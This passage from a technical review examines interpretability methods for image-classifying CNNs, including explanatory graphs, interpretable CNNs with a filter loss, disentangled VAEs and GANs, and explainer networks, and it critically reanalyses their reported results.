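Part of this difference may come from the boxes' sizes, because neither method learned to predict how large a head is. The 2016 method gave every head that matched a template the same size of box, taken from the annotated examples. A box centred exactly on the head can still fail the IoU test if its size is wrong. For example, a square box with sides 1.5 times the correct length has an IoU of 0.44.

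The box results are also less favourable to the explanatory graph when it is compared with other methods. At least one other method in Zhang and colleagues' tables beat the graph on 3 of the 6 animals in PASCAL-Part and on 12 of the 30 from ImageNet, although they write that detectors which estimate a part's size did better in very few cases. For cows, the graph located 8.2 per cent of heads correctly, against 18.7 per cent for Fast R-CNN. The graph still had the best average on both collections, at 20.3 against 15.5 per cent for Fast R-CNN on PASCAL-Part and 39.1 against 31.9 per cent on the ImageNet animals.

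### What the graph leaves out

These tests all concern where the nodes lie. To see what information the nodes carry, Zhang and colleagues set the feature maps to zero except for the activations assigned to the best-scoring 10 per cent of nodes, then used another network to rebuild the photograph. The rebuilt images showed the animal's main features but lost the background and fine detail. The researchers take this as a sign that the nodes represent the object, and describe the graph as a rough representation of the CNN.

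They also acknowledge that the method has difficulty separating textures. A texture such as fur has no steady position for a node to learn, so the model can only treat it as noise. But a classifier may rely heavily on fur, and the rebuilt photographs can't show how much of its evidence was in the discarded activations. As with a factorisation, measuring that would require running the rest of the CNN on the activations that the nodes explain.

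## Can a network be trained to keep its features apart?

The explanatory graph sorts a filter's activations into candidate parts, but the filter itself still responds to several parts. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this during training with the interpretable CNN. They changed the top of an ordinary CNN to make each filter there respond to one part of one kind of animal, without using part annotations. A mask removes the activations far from a filter's strongest response, and a filter loss penalises filters that respond in several places or to several categories.

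### Templates and the mask

The mask and the loss both rely on templates, which describe what a filter's feature map should ideally look like. A feature map with n rows and n columns has n² positive templates, one for each position μ where the part might be. At a position d steps from μ, counting horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value is

t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

The value is τ at μ and falls to −τ further away. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². A single negative template, with −τ everywhere, represents images that don't show the part.

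On a three-by-three feature map, τ is 0.5/9, or about 0.056. The central template has τ in the middle, −τ/3 at the four positions beside it and −τ in the corners. To score a feature map against a template, the method multiplies each activation by the template's value at the same position and adds the products. A map with nine units of activation at the centre and none elsewhere scores 9 × 0.056, or about 0.5, against the central template. Spreading those nine units evenly, one per position, lowers the score to (1 − 4/3 − 4) × 0.056, or about −0.24.

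| Feature map | Central template | Top-left template | Negative template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine units at the centre | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| One unit at every position | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| Five units at the top left, four at the bottom right | −0.50 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| No activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third map resembles one from a filter that responds to both a cat's head and its leg. Even its best template gives it only 0.06, because the activation at the leg counts against the activation at the head. The empty map scores highest against the negative template, as it should for an image without the part.

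The mask uses only the positive templates. In each image, it finds the filter's strongest activation, multiplies the feature map position by position with the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. In the three-by-three case, only the peak stays above zero. In the 14-by-14 maps from VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 positions, and weakens the kept activations more the further they are from the peak. It works the same way for every category, because the category of a new image is unknown.

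### The filter loss

The mask hides a second peak from the next layer, but it doesn't directly penalise the filter for producing one. The filter loss does. It turns the score s(x, T) of feature map x against template T into a probability:

p(x | T) = exp(s(x, T)) / Z_T

Z_T is the sum of exp(s(x, T)) over the feature maps of all training images. The loss is the negative mutual information between the filter's feature maps X and the templates **T**:

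Loss = −MI(X; **T**) = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x | T) log[p(x | T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the feature maps carry no information about which template applies, so lowering the loss pushes each map to fit one template clearly. Zhang and colleagues' settings give every template the same prior probability p(T), which is 1 in 10 for a three-by-three map.

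They also show that the loss splits into three terms:

Loss = −H(**T**) + H(**T**′ | X) + Σₓ p(**T**⁺, x) · H(**T**⁺ | X = x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and **T**⁺ is the set of positive templates. The term −H(**T**) is constant, so training can't change it.

H(**T**′ | X) is the category entropy, the uncertainty about whether a map fits the positive templates or the negative one. It is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.06 when one is 99 per cent likely. Lowering it pushes the filter to respond to one category and stay inactive on the others.

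The last term contains the spatial entropy, the uncertainty about the part's position in an image that shows it:

H(**T**⁺ | X = x) = −Σ_μ p̃(T_μ | x) log p̃(T_μ | x)

Here p̃(T_μ | x) is the probability of position μ, given that the part is present. The paper prints this formula without its minus sign. The spatial entropy is 0 if the map fits only one position, 0.69 if it fits two equally well and 2.20 if it fits all nine equally well.

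Neither entropy compares the filter's positions in different images. A filter that responded only to the head in half of the cat photographs and only to the leg in the rest could satisfy both. This is probably prevented because most photographs show both parts, so a filter able to detect both would usually produce two peaks and incur the penalty. This protection is weaker when one of the parts is often hidden.

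The formula contains no labels, but the training procedure here uses image labels. It needs no part annotations. To simplify the gradient, Zhang and colleagues consider only the template that each map is supposed to fit. For images of the filter's own category, which is the category whose images activate it most on average, this is the template centred on the strongest activation. For all other images, it is the negative template. The explainer network later reused this filter loss.

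A filter can also lower the loss by responding more strongly, because this makes its match to a single template much clearer even when the pattern of activations stays the same. With an activation of nine units at the centre, exp(s) is 2.7 times as large for the central template as for a corner one. With ninety units, it is about 22,000 times as large.

### Do the filters match parts better?

Zhang and colleagues converted AlexNet, VGG-16 and two shallower CNNs, VGG-M and VGG-S. In each, they applied the mask and the loss to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer added above it. The other convolutional layers started with ImageNet weights, and training then adjusted the whole network. They trained some networks to tell images of one kind of animal from other images, and others to distinguish 6 or 30 kinds.

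The method was not tested on residual networks such as ResNet-50. These networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so one feature map can contain the patterns of several filters. It is therefore unclear whether the method would work on them.

To measure part interpretability, Zhang and colleagues adapted Network Dissection, keeping its 0.5 per cent threshold but computing the IoU separately for each image. A filter matches a part in an image if the IoU exceeds 0.2, which is the IoU of two equal-sized regions when each covers a third of the other. The filter's score is its match rate for the part it matches most often. If a filter matches the head in 60 per cent of photographs with heads and the torso in 30 per cent of those with torsos, it scores 0.6.

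The next table gives the average score over all filters on PASCAL-Part, for networks trained on a single category, along with their classification accuracy.

| Network | Part interpretability: ordinary | Part interpretability: interpretable | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40% | 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82% | 94.17% |
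| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74% | 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66% | 95.39% |

Part interpretability rose for every combination of network and animal except VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251. Interpretability also rose for VGG-16 when it had to distinguish all six animals, from 0.710 to 0.938 with one of the two classification losses and from 0.723 to 0.897 with the other.

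The mask may account for some of this, because Zhang and colleagues measured the interpretable filters after masking. Suppose a filter's strongest activations are 10 and 9 at adjacent positions in one photograph and 7 in another, and the threshold keeps only the two highest across both photographs. Without the mask, both come from the first photograph, so the second has no region to compare with its parts. On a 14-by-14 map, the mask lowers the 9 to about 6.4, so each photograph has one position above the threshold.

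The parts are also large. For birds, the measure uses only the head, torso, legs and tail, and the torso includes the neck and wings. In a photograph cropped to the bird, a filter that always responded near the centre might often match the torso.

### Is it the mask or the loss?

Location instability, which is lower when a filter's distances from the landmarks vary less, also improved, falling from 0.139 to 0.096 for VGG-16 on PASCAL-Part. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the method, added two controls that help to explain this improvement. One was an ordinary CNN with an extra convolutional layer, to match the interpretable CNNs. The other had the mask but not the filter loss. The table shows location instability for the top convolutional layer on PASCAL-Part.

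| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask without filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The filter loss made almost no difference to these results, and VGG-16 did slightly better without it. The extra layer accounts for about a third of VGG-16's improvement. On the birds of CUB200-2011, it accounts for about two thirds. Location instability there was 0.137 for the ordinary VGG-16, 0.097 with an added ordinary layer and 0.076 for the interpretable version.

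A low figure isn't proof of part detectors either. A detector that always marked the centre of the crop could plausibly score about 0.09, which is close to all the results in the last two columns.

The loss had more effect in the lower of the two interpretable layers. There, VGG-16's location instability on PASCAL-Part was 0.139 with neither the mask nor the loss, 0.134 with the mask alone and 0.126 with both. On the 30 ImageNet animals, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The loss accounts for most of the improvement, which is smaller than in the layer above.

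The clearest evidence for the loss is its effect on what Zhang and colleagues call semantic purity, the share of a filter's total activation, before masking, that lies in the area the mask would keep. On PASCAL-Part, the loss raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. The loss therefore concentrates each filter's response, but a filter could have perfect purity even if its single peak fell on the head in one photograph and on the leg in the next.

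The filter loss also made filters more selective between categories. In a VGG-16 trained on six animals with one of the classification losses, the average peak activation without the filter loss was 40.5 on a filter's own category and 12.9 on the others, a ratio of about 3. With the filter loss, the averages were 948.9 and 81.5, a ratio of about 12. The larger activations fit the incentive to respond more strongly.

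In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold on one filter's peak activation to tell images of birds from random images. The average accuracy was 82.4 per cent for filters in the interpretable VGG-16 and 72.1 per cent for those in the ordinary one. A filter could do well on this test by detecting any part of a bird, or several parts.

In the network for cats, 55.8 per cent of the interpretable filters represented eyes and 32.7 per cent the nose and mouth. In the network for birds, 36.5 per cent represented the torso, 21.2 per cent the neck and 19.2 per cent the head. The filter loss applies to each filter separately, so it doesn't penalize filters for representing the same part. A network can therefore have hundreds of clear part detectors that cover only a few parts.

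### What happened to accuracy?

The interpretable CNN was less accurate than the ordinary one in all twelve single-category comparisons, which covered four networks and three image collections. The losses ranged from 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. The largest was on PASCAL-Part, where VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66 to 95.39 per cent, more than tripling its error rate.

In all eight multi-category comparisons, the interpretable CNNs were more accurate. The results are easiest to interpret for networks that had to choose one of the six animals in PASCAL-Part:

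| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 81.93% | 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 78.15% | 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 89.71% | 91.60% |

The other five comparisons used networks that made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category, and averaged the accuracy of these predictions. With 30 categories, a network that always predicted no would be right 96.7 per cent of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73 per cent and the interpretable one 97.99 per cent, so both figures overstate how well the networks could identify the categories.

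In an early version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested that clearer filters in the first rounds of training made later learning easier. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the extra layer, which the ordinary networks in the accuracy comparison lacked. The extra layer can't fully explain the method's effects, though, because the interpretable networks for single categories also had one and became less accurate.

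Despite these gains, the 2018 conference paper warns in its conclusion that accuracy may fall a little when a network has to recognise many categories. Each filter serves only one category, so a layer with 512 filters has about 17 for each of 30 categories. With a thousand categories, as in ImageNet, it would have only about one for every two. The experiments used at most 30 categories, so the gains don't contradict the warning.

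The interpretable CNNs were also somewhat easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to cause a wrong answer. For VGG-M, the average change needed was 0.00243 for the interpretable network and 0.00302 for the ordinary one. For VGG-16, it was 0.00280 against 0.00293, a small gap given how much the results varied between images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the loss of texture information.

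### Separating pose from lighting

Researchers who work on image generation also speak of disentangling, but they usually mean separating the factors that vary between images, such as pose, lighting and hairstyle in a collection of faces. A factor such as pose affects the whole face, whereas a part such as the nose occupies one region of it.

One such model, the β-VAE, is based on the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from z. For each image, the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z | x) over the numbers instead of exact values. Training maximises

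E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which the numbers are usually independent and normally distributed. With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. According to *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018), values above 1 should separate the factors better.

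The penalty discourages the encoder from storing information in the code. Suppose the encoder gives one number a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while p(z) has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The KL divergence is ½(1 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01) ≈ 2.3. With β = 4, the penalty is about 9.2, so encoding the number this precisely is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 9.2. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that the penalty limits how much information the code can carry and encourages its numbers to be independent, but also makes reconstructions less faithful.

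Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, instead modified a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator turns random numbers into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN divides the generator's input into noise z and a code c, and requires the image to reveal the code:

min over G, Q; max over D: V(D, G) − λ · (E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c))

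V(D, G) is the usual adversarial objective for the generator G and the discriminator D. An additional network, Q, is trained to recover the code from the generated image x. The bracketed expression is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image. InfoGAN therefore rewards mutual information, as the filter loss does, but between an image and its code rather than between a feature map and a position.

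For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous ones. The first came to represent the type of digit, and the other two its rotation and width. When they matched each of the ten values to a digit, the first code classified digits with a 5 per cent error rate. On images of three-dimensional faces, the codes captured pose, elevation, lighting and the width of the face. Zhang and Zhu list glasses, hairstyle and emotion among the factors the method learned from photographs of celebrities.

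InfoGAN needed no labels for these factors, but its design relied on some knowledge of the data. Chen and colleagues chose a code with ten values for a dataset with ten digit classes. People also had to inspect the generated images to find out what each code meant.

### Why separation needs assumptions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the images alone can't determine the right factors. Suppose that the width w and the rotation r of a digit are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

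a = (w + r)/√2 and b = (r − w)/√2

The factors a and b are also independent, with standard normal distributions. A generator that takes a and b, converts them back to w and r and then draws the digit produces the same images with the same frequencies. But a change in width changes both a and b. The images don't determine which pair of factors produced them, so if a method that uses only the images separates one pair, it mixes the other.

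Bau and colleagues applied the same kind of rotation to AlexNet's filters. The theorem also covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, including uniformly distributed ones, for which a simple rotation wouldn't work. For any such set, infinitely many alternative sets produce the same distribution of images, with each new factor depending on all the old ones.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on real images, which may have structure that favours one set of factors, and a method may be designed to favour that set too. Both conditions are necessary, so separation depends on assumptions about both the data and the model. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) stated one such assumption, that the images densely sample factors that vary continuously. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*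 (2020) repeats the theorem and argues that researchers should state their assumptions explicitly.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods based on VAEs, six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven image collections. The starting point and penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked well on another collection. They also did not find that better separation reduced the number of examples needed to learn a later task.

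A method can meet its own training objective for separating features without separating them in the representation people use. Most of the VAE methods made the values sampled from the encoder's distributions uncorrelated. But researchers usually use the means of these distributions as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew stronger.

### What the filter loss assumes

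The theorem doesn't apply directly to interpretable CNNs, because they use image labels and don't try to recover the factors behind an image. But what counts as a separate feature under the filter loss still depends on the loss's assumptions. The most important assumption is that a shape repeated across an object is texture, so the loss lets a filter respond in only one region of an image.

In practice, the rule depends on distance. On VGG-16's 14-by-14 map, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. If a cat's eyes are two positions apart, the template centred on one eye still has a positive value at the other, and a filter may respond to both. If a car's wheels are eight positions apart, the second wheel receives the full negative weight, as would a distant patch of fur. The network would need a separate filter for each wheel, or filters that respond to only one of them. Conversely, a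 filter that responded to fur in one small area would satisfy the spatial term, even though fur is a texture.

The loss also assumes that categories don't share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes look different enough in context to need separate filters. That argument is harder to defend for the wheels of cars and buses. The loss would penalise a shared wheel detector for responding to two categories, even though the detector would represent a single part well. The early version of the paper proposed filters for shared parts and for textures as future work.

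According to the 2019 account, each image must also contain only one object. In a photograph of two cats, a perfect head detector would have two peaks, and the mask would remove one of them if the heads were far enough apart. The method is also unsuitable for low layers, which mostly represent textures. With these restrictions, it suits cropped photographs of animals, the only images in the tests, much better than street scenes or satellite pictures.

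### Other networks with separate features

Capsule networks, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017, change the structure of the network instead of adding a penalty to its filters. A capsule is a group of activations that together describe one thing, such as a part and its pose. Dynamic routing sends each capsule's output mainly to the higher capsules whose outputs match its predictions, so the network can represent an object as a tree of parts. Zhang and colleagues note only that each capsule may encode a specific meaning, and the design doesn't guarantee that a person could name that meaning.

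Later methods each relaxed some of the filter loss's assumptions. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a filter respond in one place. The method trains a gate that assigns each filter to one or a few categories and lets the filter's activations through only for images of those categories. Related categories can therefore share a filter. But the gate separates only categories, not parts, so a filter assigned to cats could still respond to both heads and legs. Liang and colleagues report that their networks helped locate objects and detect adversarial images.

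Compositional CNNs, introduced in 2021, train filters in groups instead of using position templates. Filters in the same group learn to respond to the same regions, and different groups learn to respond to different regions. This lets filters represent regions without a fixed shape, which the interpretable CNN would treat as texture. The method also takes the relation between filters into account, which the filter loss does not.

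Concept whitening, from 2020, starts with concepts that people have chosen. It removes the correlations between a layer's features, then rotates them so that each chosen concept lines up with one feature. The rotation is similar to the one in Locatello and colleagues' argument, but example images of each concept determine which rotation to use. People have to collect these images, but they know in advance what the aligned features are meant to represent.

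By 2026, researchers were also training vision transformers, such as RATS, to learn separate parts. Unlike the interpretable CNN, RATS needs no image labels.

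## How does an unsupervised explainer network rewrite CNN features as parts?

Zhang and colleagues introduced the explainer network in May 2018. It uses the filter loss of the interpretable CNN but leaves the original CNN, the performer, unchanged. The explainer is a second network attached to one of the performer's layers. It translates that layer's mixed feature maps into maps of object parts and is trained to reproduce the performer's later features from them.

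The performer still makes the predictions, so its accuracy can't fall. Any information that the translation loses becomes a gap in the explanation instead.

### Two tracks and a decoder

The explainer takes its input from the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16, and from the fourth of five in AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S. This input then goes through two tracks.

The interpretable track has two convolutional layers, each followed by a mask that keeps only the activations near a filter's peak. The filter loss pushes its filters to respond to one part each. The ordinary track has a single convolutional layer with neither mask nor filter loss. Zhang and colleagues added it so that the explainer would not have to pass off textures and noise as parts. The explainer then mixes the two outputs:

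x_enc = p · x_interp + (1 − p) · x_ordin

During training, the explainer learns the weight p, a single number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.9 and the interpretable and ordinary tracks produce 10 and 5 at some position, the result is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. If the ordinary track produced 90 instead, it would contribute 9, as much as the interpretable track, despite the high p. The explainer therefore normalises the outputs to make their sizes comparable.

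A decoder with two fully connected layers uses the mixture to estimate the features of the performer's fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which rebuilds its input, the explainer rebuilds features that the performer computes from the explainer's input. To test these reconstructions, the researchers put the rebuilt fc7 features into the performer, which then finished the classification.

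### What training rewards

Training minimises three terms:

Loss = Σₗ λₗ ‖xₗ − xₗ*‖² − η log p + Σ_f λ_f Loss_f(x_f)

In the first term, xₗ is the decoder's version of a fully connected layer and xₗ* is the performer's. The second term rewards a high p, since −log p falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.9. The third term sums the filter loss over the interpretable filters. The constants λₗ, η and λ_f set the relative weights of the terms.

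Without the first term, the explainer could produce clear part maps but lose most of the performer's information. The second term discourages it from sending everything through the ordinary track, which would reproduce the performer's features well without explaining them.

The next table gives the learned values of p. "One animal" means that each performer's task was to distinguish a single kind of animal from other images, and "six animals" means that its task was to recognise all six kinds in PASCAL-Part.

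| Performer | PASCAL-Part, one animal | PASCAL-Part, six animals | CUB200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.71 | – | 0.58 |
| VGG-M | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VGG-S | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| VGG-16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The paper's main table swaps the first two columns, and the 2019 abstract repeats this. The appendix is almost certainly right, because its figures for the individual animals average to the values shown here for one animal, and because the main table lists a six-animal result for AlexNet, which the researchers never trained on that task.

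Zhang and colleagues interpret VGG-16's p of 0.96 as meaning that about 96 per cent of the performer's feature information can be represented as object parts and about 4 per cent comes from textures and noise. But the loss directly rewards a high p, with a weight, η, that the researchers set to 1,000,000 for three of the networks and 150,000 for VGG-16. They noted that applying the filter loss to a blend of the two tracks also encouraged a large p.

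The reward doesn't completely determine p, since AlexNet and VGG-S had the same η and reached p values of 0.58 and 0.95 on birds. But p measures how strongly each track contributes to the mixture, not how much information it carries, so a weak signal from the ordinary track might still decide a classification. Switching that track off and measuring the drop in accuracy would test this more directly.

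### Are the new filters steadier?

The main evidence that the explainer's filters represent parts is their lower location instability. Each table cell gives the performer's figure, then the explainer's.

| Performer | PASCAL-Part, one animal | PASCAL-Part, six animals | CUB200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 → 0.096 | – | 0.1502 → 0.0906 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 → 0.097 | 0.135 → 0.097 | 0.1476 → 0.0815 |
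| VGG-S | 0.139 → 0.094 | 0.138 → 0.107 | 0.1481 → 0.0704 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 → 0.090 | 0.128 → 0.109 | 0.1373 → 0.0490 |

The explainer did better in every comparison. These figures average over all the filters in a layer, so they avoid the selection that favoured the explanatory graph. But the range in the paper's summary, 35.7 to 68.8 per cent of the performer's instability, leaves out the six-animal results, where the figure for the VGG-16 explainer was 85 per cent.

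The comparison also gives the explainer an extra layer. Zhang and colleagues compared its second interpretable layer with the performer's top convolutional layer because both sit between the same input and the fully connected layers. The explainer has two convolutional layers between those points, while VGG-16 has one. In the work on interpretable CNNs, adding one ordinary layer to VGG-16 had produced an improvement on birds nearly half as large as the explainer's. That work also found that the mask mattered far more than the filter loss in the top layer on PASCAL-Part. The explainer experiments have no version with the mask but without the filter loss, so they can't separate these effects.

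The result on birds is more convincing because a detector that always marked the centre of the crop could plausibly match VGG-16's 0.090 on PASCAL-Part but probably not its 0.049 on birds.

A steady filter can still represent a very broad part. In one explainer for birds, the researchers assigned 58 filters to the head, 167 to the neck and 243 to the torso, but none to anything as specific as a beak or an eye. The interpretable CNNs had similarly concentrated on a few parts.

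All four performers are CNNs without skip connections, and all the images show animals. The explainer results therefore give no direct evidence about residual networks such as ResNet-50, or about vehicles, furniture and other objects. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same group, repeats the warning that skip connections make part features harder to learn.

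### How much does the translation lose?

The main text reports classification errors only for the six-animal task, where the rebuilt features did almost as well as the originals. The appendix has the other results:

| Performer | PASCAL-Part, six animals | PASCAL-Part, one animal | CUB200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | 4.60% → 8.20% | 4.41% → 10.98% |
| VGG-M | 6.12% → 6.62% | 3.18% → 8.58% | 2.66% → 6.84% |
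| VGG-S | 5.95% → 6.97% | 2.26% → 10.97% | 2.76% → 8.53% |
| VGG-16 | 2.03% → 2.17% | 1.34% → 6.12% | 1.09% → 6.04% |

In the last two columns, the rebuilt features multiplied the error rate by 1.8 to 5.5. The largest proportional increase was for VGG-16 on birds, which also had the steadiest filters. So the conclusion that the explainer reconstructs the performer's features "without losing much information" fits the six-animal results, but not the other eight.

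Even the six-animal figures may look better than they should. An ordinary VGG-M choosing among these six animals had been wrong 18 per cent of the time, so the 6 per cent error here is probably an average over separate yes-or-no answers. If so, always answering no would give an error of only 16.7 per cent, and a difference of half a percentage point is less reassuring.

The explainer was meant to make features interpretable without losing accuracy, and the performer does keep its accuracy. But the explainers themselves were less accurate than the previous year's interpretable CNNs, which were trained on the same single-animal tasks. The interpretable CNNs had error rates of 4.5 to 6.1 per cent. All four explainers did worse, at 6.1 to 11.0 per cent, although their filters were about equally steady. Someone who needs an accurate network that is already separated into parts would therefore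 do better to train an interpretable CNN, while the explainer is useful when the performer can't be changed.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the explainer to classify the images correctly instead of reproducing fc6 and fc7. They write in the main text that this version outperformed the performer, but in the appendix they claim only that it sometimes did. It did better in 7 of the 11 comparisons. One exception was VGG-16 on the six animals, where its error was 2.49 per cent against the performer's 2.03.

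The classification-trained version also helps to explain the losses in the table. For VGG-16 on single animals, its error was 1.76 per cent, compared with 6.12 per cent for the real explainer, so the two-track design can carry enough information to classify well. The real explainer probably loses accuracy because squared error treats all differences in fc6 and fc7 alike, whether or not they affect the classification. Zhang and colleagues rightly don't treat the classification-trained version as an explanation, because it learned from the correct answers rather than from the performer.

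### Which labels does the explainer use?

The 2018 paper claims that the explainer learned without annotations of sample labels (the categories of the images), object parts or textures. The appendix supports this claim for parts and textures, but not for sample labels.

The explainer uses the same rule as the interpretable CNN to choose which template each feature map should fit, and that rule requires the category of every image. In the single-animal experiments, the researchers also used only images of the target animal to estimate how much to normalise the tracks' outputs.

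The performer's predictions could have replaced the labels, probably with similar results, since the performer was rarely wrong. The appendix doesn't describe such a substitution. In the 2019 abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim only that they used no annotations of parts or textures to guide the separation, which is accurate.

The explainer is unsupervised only in that it is trained without labels for what the parts are or where they are, because training the performer and cropping the photographs both relied on labels.

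### Were the parts already in the performer?

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the performer represents parts separately. Suppose a filter in the performer responds to a cat's head with 5 and to its leg with 3, and the next layer adds the two to get 8. An explainer could put the 5 in a head filter and the 3 in a leg filter, and its decoder could add them to get 8 again. The reconstruction error would be zero, but the performer would never have used the head separately from the leg.

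The explainer also has plenty of capacity to learn about parts itself. With a VGG-16 performer, its three convolutional layers and its decoder have about 127 million weights, while VGG-16 has about 138 million. Some of the explainer's weights, including all of the decoder's, start as copies of the performer's. This should keep the explainer close to the performer at first, but training can change all the weights. The low location instability shows that part positions can be computed from the performer's features, but not that the performer computes them.

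One useful control would be to train an explainer on a performer with random weights. If its filters were just as steady, the filter loss and the mask would be creating the parts. Another would be to remove the explainer's filters for the head and check whether the performer's output changes as it does when the head is covered in the photograph.

Distillation methods train a simpler model to imitate a network. According to the field guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), interpreting the simpler model gives little insight into the network's internal representation, though it can reveal features and rules that account for the network's behaviour. This limitation applies less strongly to the explainer, which reads one of the performer's hidden layers and has to reproduce two others. Matching hidden features is a stricter requirement than matching answers, but the cat example satisfies it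 too.

Chen and colleagues showed that an explainer can match a performer's output and still give the wrong reasons. Their explainer doesn't search for parts. It starts from detectors for n known concepts and divides the performer's score ŷ for image I among them:

ŷ ≈ α₁(I)·y₁ + α₂(I)·y₂ + … + αₙ(I)·yₙ + b

Each y is the strength of a concept in the image, and a 152-layer network computes the weights α separately for every image. Many sets of weights give the same score. If two concepts have strengths 2 and 3 and the score is 12, then the weights (6, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 2) all fit perfectly, but they attribute the score to the first concept, to the second, and equally to both, respectively.

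An explainer trained only to match the score tended to rely on a few concepts and ignore most of the strongly active filters. Chen and colleagues called this bias-interpreting. To reduce it, they pushed the weights towards the performer's gradients early in training and gradually weakened this constraint.

The researchers tested both versions on interpretable CNNs whose filters people had labeled with part names. To get a reference value for each part's contribution, they removed all the activations for that part and measured how much the performer's score changed. The average error in the estimated contributions of dogs' parts, as a share of the average score, was 0.164 without the extra pressure and 0.089 with it. For eyes, it fell from 0.399 to 0.181. The two versions' accuracy in classifying dogs differed by at most 1.8 percentage points on any of the four networks, so accuracy would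 hardly have revealed that one explanation was much worse than the other.

This result is about contributions to a score, so it doesn't prove that the 2018 explainer misrepresents its performers. The reference is also imperfect, because it assumes that the effects of removing different parts add up. But the result shows why classifying with the rebuilt features is a weak test of whether an explanation is faithful.

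### Explanation modules from other groups

The idea of attaching a second network to a frozen CNN had already been published by May 2018. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) described such a network eight months earlier. Its explanation module, later called XNN, compresses a fully connected layer into a few features, which a linear model combines to reproduce one of the CNN's outputs. The module uses no concept labels. For the European goldfinch, the two main features highlighted golden feathers and a red forehead.

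A single feature equal to the output would reproduce it perfectly but explain nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore also required the features to reconstruct part of the original layer, and penalised features that resembled each other. The reconstruction penalty for each activation in the layer is log(1 + q·Q), where Q is its average squared error and q is a constant. With q = 1, the total penalty is 7.9 for two activations with errors of 50 each, but 4.6 if one has an error of 100 and the other has none. The penalty is therefore lower when some activations are reconstructed well and others poorly. The explainer uses plain squared error, which does not encourage it in this way to ignore what is irrelevant to the output.

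The same team at Oregon State University later explained what had gone wrong in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). The paper describes a category in which half the images show feature A, the other half show feature B, and either feature is enough to recognise the category. A single explanatory feature for "A or B" predicts the category perfectly, so the loss does not push the network to separate A from B. This happened with downy woodpeckers, where one feature highlighted the red spot on the heads of males but a different area on females. Similar cases appeared in many of the team's experiments.

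The 2018 explainer could merge parts in the same way, because its filter loss doesn't compare a filter's positions in different images.

XNN was difficult to test for related reasons. On CUB200-2011, each feature covered about 7 of the 15 annotated parts on average, which reviewers considered too many. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* attributes some of this to the annotations, since six of the parts lie close together on the head and each is marked only by a point. It also describes the parts in PASCAL-Part as too coarse for this kind of test. The evidence for the 2018 explainer comes from these two datasets.

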